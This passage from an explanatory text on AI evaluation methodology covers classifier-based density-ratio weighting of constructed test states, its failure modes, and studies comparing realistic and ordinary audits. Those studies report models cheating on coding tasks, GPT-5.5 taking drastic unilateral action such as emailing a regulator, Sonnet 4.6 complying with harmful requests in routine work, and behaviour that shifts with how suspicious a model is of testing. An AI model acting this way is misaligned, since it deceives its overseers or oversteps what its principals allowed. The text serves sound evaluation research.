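If a comparison shows that the constructed states differ from real ones, the tester can sometimes correct for the difference without writing new states. The tester weights each constructed state by its density ratio, P(c) / Q(c), so that kinds of states that are too common in the test count for less. In the earlier rare-event methods, the tester could calculate such weights from two models' token probabilities. Nobody can calculate the probability that real users produce a particular chat, so here the tester has to estimate the ratio.

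The classifier from the two-sample test can do this. *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (2019) explains that the likelihood ratio equals the classifier's odds multiplied by a known constant. If s(c) is the classifier's probability that state c is real, and the training data contain n_P real and n_Q constructed states, then

P(c) / Q(c) = [s(c) / (1 − s(c))] × (n_Q / n_P).

In the earlier example, real chats split 98 to 2 between an ordinary kind (0.1% failures) and a rare kind (20%), but the tester wrote 500 histories of each and overestimated the failure rate twentyfold. With equal numbers of real and constructed chats, a good classifier would give an ordinary history a 66% probability of being real and a rare one about 4%. The weights are then 1.96 and 0.04, which bring the estimate back to the true rate:

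0.5 × 1.96 × 0.001 + 0.5 × 0.04 × 0.20 ≈ 0.5%.

The tester didn't have to know the shares of the two kinds, but did need a sample of real chats. There are several ways for this correction to fail:

- **Missing states.** If the tester wrote no histories of the rare kind, no weight can add them.
- **Easily separated sets.** If a classifier recognizes almost every constructed state, a few states that look real receive nearly all the weight. With 1,000 histories, one weight of 500 and 999 weights of 0.5 leave about as much information as four equally weighted histories.
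- **Overconfident classifiers.** A change in s(c) from 0.99 to 0.999 barely affects accuracy, but it multiplies the weight by ten.
- **Irrelevant differences.** If the constructed histories have unusual formatting, the classifier may base the weights on that and ignore the user's mood, which might affect the failure rate much more.
- **A different environment.** Weights change how much each state counts, not what the model does in it, so they can't correct errors like the one in the calculator-hacking forecast.

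### Matching states and matching failure rates

If the system is equally likely to fail in a given state in the constructed test and in deployment, its failure rates in the two settings can differ by at most the total variation distance (TV) between their state distributions. This limit is more informative for common failures than for rare ones. If TV is 0.001 and the failure rate in the test is 5%, the deployment rate is between 4.9% and 5.1%, apart from sampling error. With the same TV, if the failure rate in the test is 1 in 100,000 replies, the deployment rate could be about a hundred times as high.

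The limit also doesn't apply when the comparison omits part of the state, such as the stored note that the tester left out in an earlier example. If the note is also missing from the transcripts being compared, a classifier may be unable to tell the two sets apart even though the true failure rate is 0.5% and the test's is 0.2%. Comparing the failure rates directly, with about 4,800 real replies and as many test replies, would give the tester an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% level.

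Conversely, two sets can look very different and still produce similar failure rates. Kissane and colleagues found that their more realistic audits didn't significantly change how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 cheated on coding tasks, even though the win rate had risen sevenfold. Claude Sonnet 3.7's cheating rate rose slightly, but the estimates were imprecise.

In the experiments by Ahlqvist and colleagues, scores for concerning behavior were higher in the more realistic audits for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and lower for GPT-5.5. Much of GPT-5.5's concerning behavior in the ordinary audits consisted of drastic actions, such as emailing a regulator after finding evidence of wrongdoing when nobody was available to ask. The realistic audits were subtler and usually included someone to ask, so GPT-5.5 raised its concerns with that person instead. Sonnet 4.6 more often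 went along with harmful requests when they were part of routine work. Revising the audits changed the situations as well as their realism, so the experiments can't show how much of the difference came from the models being less suspicious.

Lim and Neo's results show most clearly the difference between how realistic a scenario is and how often it occurs in real use. The realism of their audits barely differed between scenarios, but the behavior they were looking for appeared in 1% to 94% of runs, depending mainly on the scenario. A tester could therefore get a similar realism score from any of these scenarios, but the score would not indicate how often the situation occurs in real use.
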